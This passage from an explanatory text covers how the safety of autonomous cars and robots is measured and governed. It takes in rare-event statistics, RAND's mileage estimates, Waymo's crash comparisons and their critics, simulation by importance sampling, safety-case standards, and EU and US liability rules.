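Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the bound is 3%, so a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day could still fail 30 times a day. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications.

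The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but showing that would take a longer test. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so claiming a rate below 3% then takes 158 trials, compared with 100 if there are no failures. The trials must also resemble the robot's future work, because a hundred grasps of one cup under one lamp are weak evidence of how reliably the robot will grasp other cups in other lighting.

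### Why deaths are the hardest harm to measure

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied the same reasoning to cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its developer would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries needs only 3.9 million miles.

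Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the developer would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. The relative uncertainty in a count of $x$ deaths shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{x}$, and the car would have about 99 deaths over that distance. The human death rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

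Showing that a system is dangerous is much easier than showing that it is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

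### New software and new cities

An update can make old evidence less relevant. One of Cruise's cars hit a bus because of code the company had been using for ten weeks, and miles driven before it introduced that code were no evidence about the fault.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, so each version covers 16 million miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 0.17 deaths over that distance. A version exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have an 84% chance of causing no deaths before it was replaced.

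If a programmer has rewritten only the parking routine, a developer can convincingly argue that much of the old evidence still applies because most of the software is unchanged. That argument is harder to defend after retraining a neural network, which can change its behaviour in situations the developer never meant to affect. Stanford Law School recommends validating the system again after each material change, with tests that things that used to work still do, and a written decision that the system is still within its approved conditions.

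Moving a car to a new city changes how often it meets each kind of hazard. For example, a car might have one serious crash per 100 million miles on dry roads and one per million miles in snow. If it moved from a city without snow to one where 5% of its miles were snowy, its overall crash rate would rise almost sixfold, even with the same software.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences.

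| Crashes that involved | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo's mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but the company says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone. RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths over that distance, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries.

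Even the figure for serious injuries rests on three crashes. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, which would mean a reduction of 85% to 99%. That count could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. In Atlanta, Waymo recorded no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of recording none.

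Estimates of rare severe crashes based on common minor ones can be wrong in either direction. Human drivers in this comparison had 5.7 serious-injury crashes for every 100 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones instead of three. Here the estimate would have been too pessimistic, but it could be far too optimistic for a machine with an unusual dangerous behaviour, such as driving on after running someone over.

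### Who checked the figures, and what critics object to

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from IIHS, which is funded by US insurers, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. It uses crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. By city, they had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where they had driven few miles (Carrier Management, 2026).

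The study is a preprint, and its data on driverless cars come from reports that the companies file themselves, so it is a better check on Waymo's analysis than on the underlying reports. Insurance claims are a useful second source because people outside the companies file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo worked on the comparison with the insurer Swiss Re, so it was not independent of the company.

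Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on existing roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average seems right for deciding whether a fleet reduces injuries overall, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a particular crash was acceptable, since a court might ask what a careful driver would have done.

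Differences in reporting also affect the comparison with human drivers, because driverless-car companies must report many crashes that are too minor to involve the police. US officials estimate that police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises its injury figure for human drivers to account for this. Without the correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Many of the cars are also empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied crashes that had caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had people in it, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. If we raise Waymo's injury crashes in proportion to Jang's figures, they are still about 72% below the human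 benchmark. This is only a rough check, because Jang's data include other companies and earlier years.

Towing can be a misleading measure of how severe a crash was. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight.

Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, includes almost no driving in snow and combines many software versions. It is strong evidence that the complete service, including remote staff and cautious driving, has had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on those streets. It doesn't show that every component is good, because a car with a poor forecaster could still have a good record if it drove slowly and braked early.

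### Making rare events common in simulation

A simulator can create dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator. The estimated collision rate over $N$ simulated runs is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{collision in run } i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

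Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once in every 10,000 times it passes a parked van, and the car hits 1% of the people who do. The collision rate is one per million passes, so an ordinary test would need about 100 million passes to produce 100 collisions. In the simulator, someone steps out on every second pass, so 20,000 passes produce about 100 collisions. Each counts as $1/5{,}000$ of a collision because the simulator makes the situation 5,000 times more common. The estimate is again one per million passes, but the test needs only one five-thousandth as many passes.

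Importance sampling reduces random error but cannot correct wrong assumptions. If people really step out once in 2,000 passes, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. If the simulated pedestrians jump back more reliably than real ones, the 1% is too low. A hazard that the simulator never generates adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on real roads.

The method reduces the mileage needed to estimate the effect of known hazards, but developers still need real driving to discover new hazards and to measure how often each hazard occurs. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation and accelerated testing, and they expect some uncertainty to remain at release.

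### What a safety case has to argue

No single test can show that a machine is ready for release, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Waymo prepares one before it releases a new configuration and afterwards uses its crash record to check whether the process worked.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to state their safety claims, support them with evidence, explain why the evidence is sufficient and submit the whole argument to an independent assessor. After release, developers must track measurements that would reveal a false claim. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage.

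For the delivery robot in the previous section, the main claim might be that it doesn't hit people at crossings. This could depend on smaller claims that it detects people, predicts where they will go and stops in time. Engineers can support the claim about stopping with brake tests and physics. Their evidence for learned predictions is mostly statistical and holds only for conditions like those they tested. A stronger argument wouldn't rely on the predictions, for example by showing that the robot is slow enough to stop even when they are wrong.

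ISO 21448 covers cases that ISO 26262 does not, where a car works as designed but still causes harm. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that hides a cyclist from the camera. They reduce the risk from the conditions they find and argue that those they haven't found pose an acceptably small risk.

A learned predictor can fail on a combination of conditions that nobody would think to list, like a pickup towed backwards at an angle. The planner can trigger more failures by choosing actions whose results the model predicts too favourably. Developers can estimate how much they have missed from how often they still find something new. If 40 of 2,000 recorded near misses were each the only one of their kind, about 2% of future near misses in the same conditions should be of a kind nobody has recorded. This estimate gives little information about how severe those will be.

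ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it turn the vehicle's safety goals into requirements for the AI component, specify the data that component needs and argue that its remaining errors are acceptable. The requirements and the data are both hard to specify for a large world model. A requirement such as "the predicted position of a pedestrian must be within 30 centimetres" can't be applied directly to a latent state, which contains no position in centimetres. As for the data, V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from internet video that no one selected to cover road hazards.

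Zou also warns that the planner, simulator, runtime monitor and safety case may rest on different assumptions. If the simulator assumes the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, but the safety case assumes only 5 to allow for worn tyres, good simulation results don't support the claim in the safety case.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots, but not ordinary road vehicles. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. A world model that only plans how to pick up parcels may not fall into this category if a conventional sensor stops the arm when people are near. The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety function separate from the learned model, which is probably good engineering in any case. It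 is unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving if its developer freezes it before delivery.

The EU's AI Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For robots, the Machinery Regulation comes before anything the Act eventually adds. For cars, most of the technical duties will have to come through the EU's separate rules for approving vehicles.

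The United States has no federal driving test that an automated car must pass before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection. Some states also require permits. If a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy, which for driving software may be a remote update.

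The comparisons above rely partly on crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says the federal monitoring system needs improvement. Most companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Companies also fill in the forms inconsistently. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the "None" entries from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

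Robots have no equivalent public crash database. American employers must report a worker's death to the workplace safety regulator within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24. These reports record the injury, but employers don't have to include what the robot's software predicted.

### The case for using existing safety law

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to assess a world model for safety-critical use. VBench, for example, measures how good a generated video looks and how well it follows the prompt, but not whether it obeys physical laws. Newer benchmarks such as VideoPhy test physical common sense, and WorldArena tests whether models are useful for training and planning. But a model can score highly and still reason poorly about physics or be sensitive to changed conditions.

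They want safeguards to depend on where and how a model is used rather than on its type. Until measurements improve, they want existing physical-safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests.

There is a good case for setting rules for what a machine does, whatever software controls it. A rule that a robot arm must stop before it reaches a worker applies equally to a video model, a latent-state model and a program without any machine learning, so developers can't escape it by renaming their model. Vehicle regulators also obtained recalls for mistaken forecasts without a law about world models.

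Existing safety regimes don't cover every hazard. ISO 10218 doesn't cover home robots, and a recall usually comes after something has gone wrong. A regulator that inspects one finished product may also miss a fault in a learned simulator that many manufacturers use. Zhang and colleagues therefore want the US standards agency NIST to develop shared evaluation methods, while the agencies for each sector define the conditions in which a product has to work.

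They disclose that their institute has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that Li runs World Labs. All three companies build world models and might prefer to avoid a single strict set of rules for them. The proposal for independent tests less obviously serves the companies' interests.

### Who answers for harm

In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Uber settled with the victim's family. That outcome is hard to repeat when a car has no operator, so responsibility is likely to shift to the companies that build and run it.

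Who is responsible for an injury may depend on details the injured person can't see. Suppose a hospital robot crushes a visitor's hand. The model's developer may have trained it on too few examples of people, or the company that assembled the robot may have put the camera where a tray blocks its view. The hospital may have used the robot in a corridor the manufacturer had excluded. Zhang and colleagues think harm is harder to trace to one cause when a machine uses a learned model to interpret its surroundings, but they don't think this removes anyone's responsibility.

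Stanford Law School recommends that these companies agree before deployment on who keeps the evidence, who announces updates and who can stop the machines. It also recommends that one party be clearly responsible for the finished system. Such contracts can settle how the companies share the cost, but the visitor has not signed them and needs someone to claim compensation from.

In the United States, the visitor would usually bring a claim under state law for negligence or a defective product. An injured employee generally receives workers' compensation and can't sue the employer for negligence, but may be able to sue the robot's maker. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects caused by updates they control.

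The claimant still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues propose a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. Stanford Law School would add the software version and any command that a safety layer blocked or changed. If the manufacturer holds these records, an EU court can order it to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if it fails to do so. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that can't explain why its world model moved a robot arm towards someone's hand may therefore find the case harder to defend.
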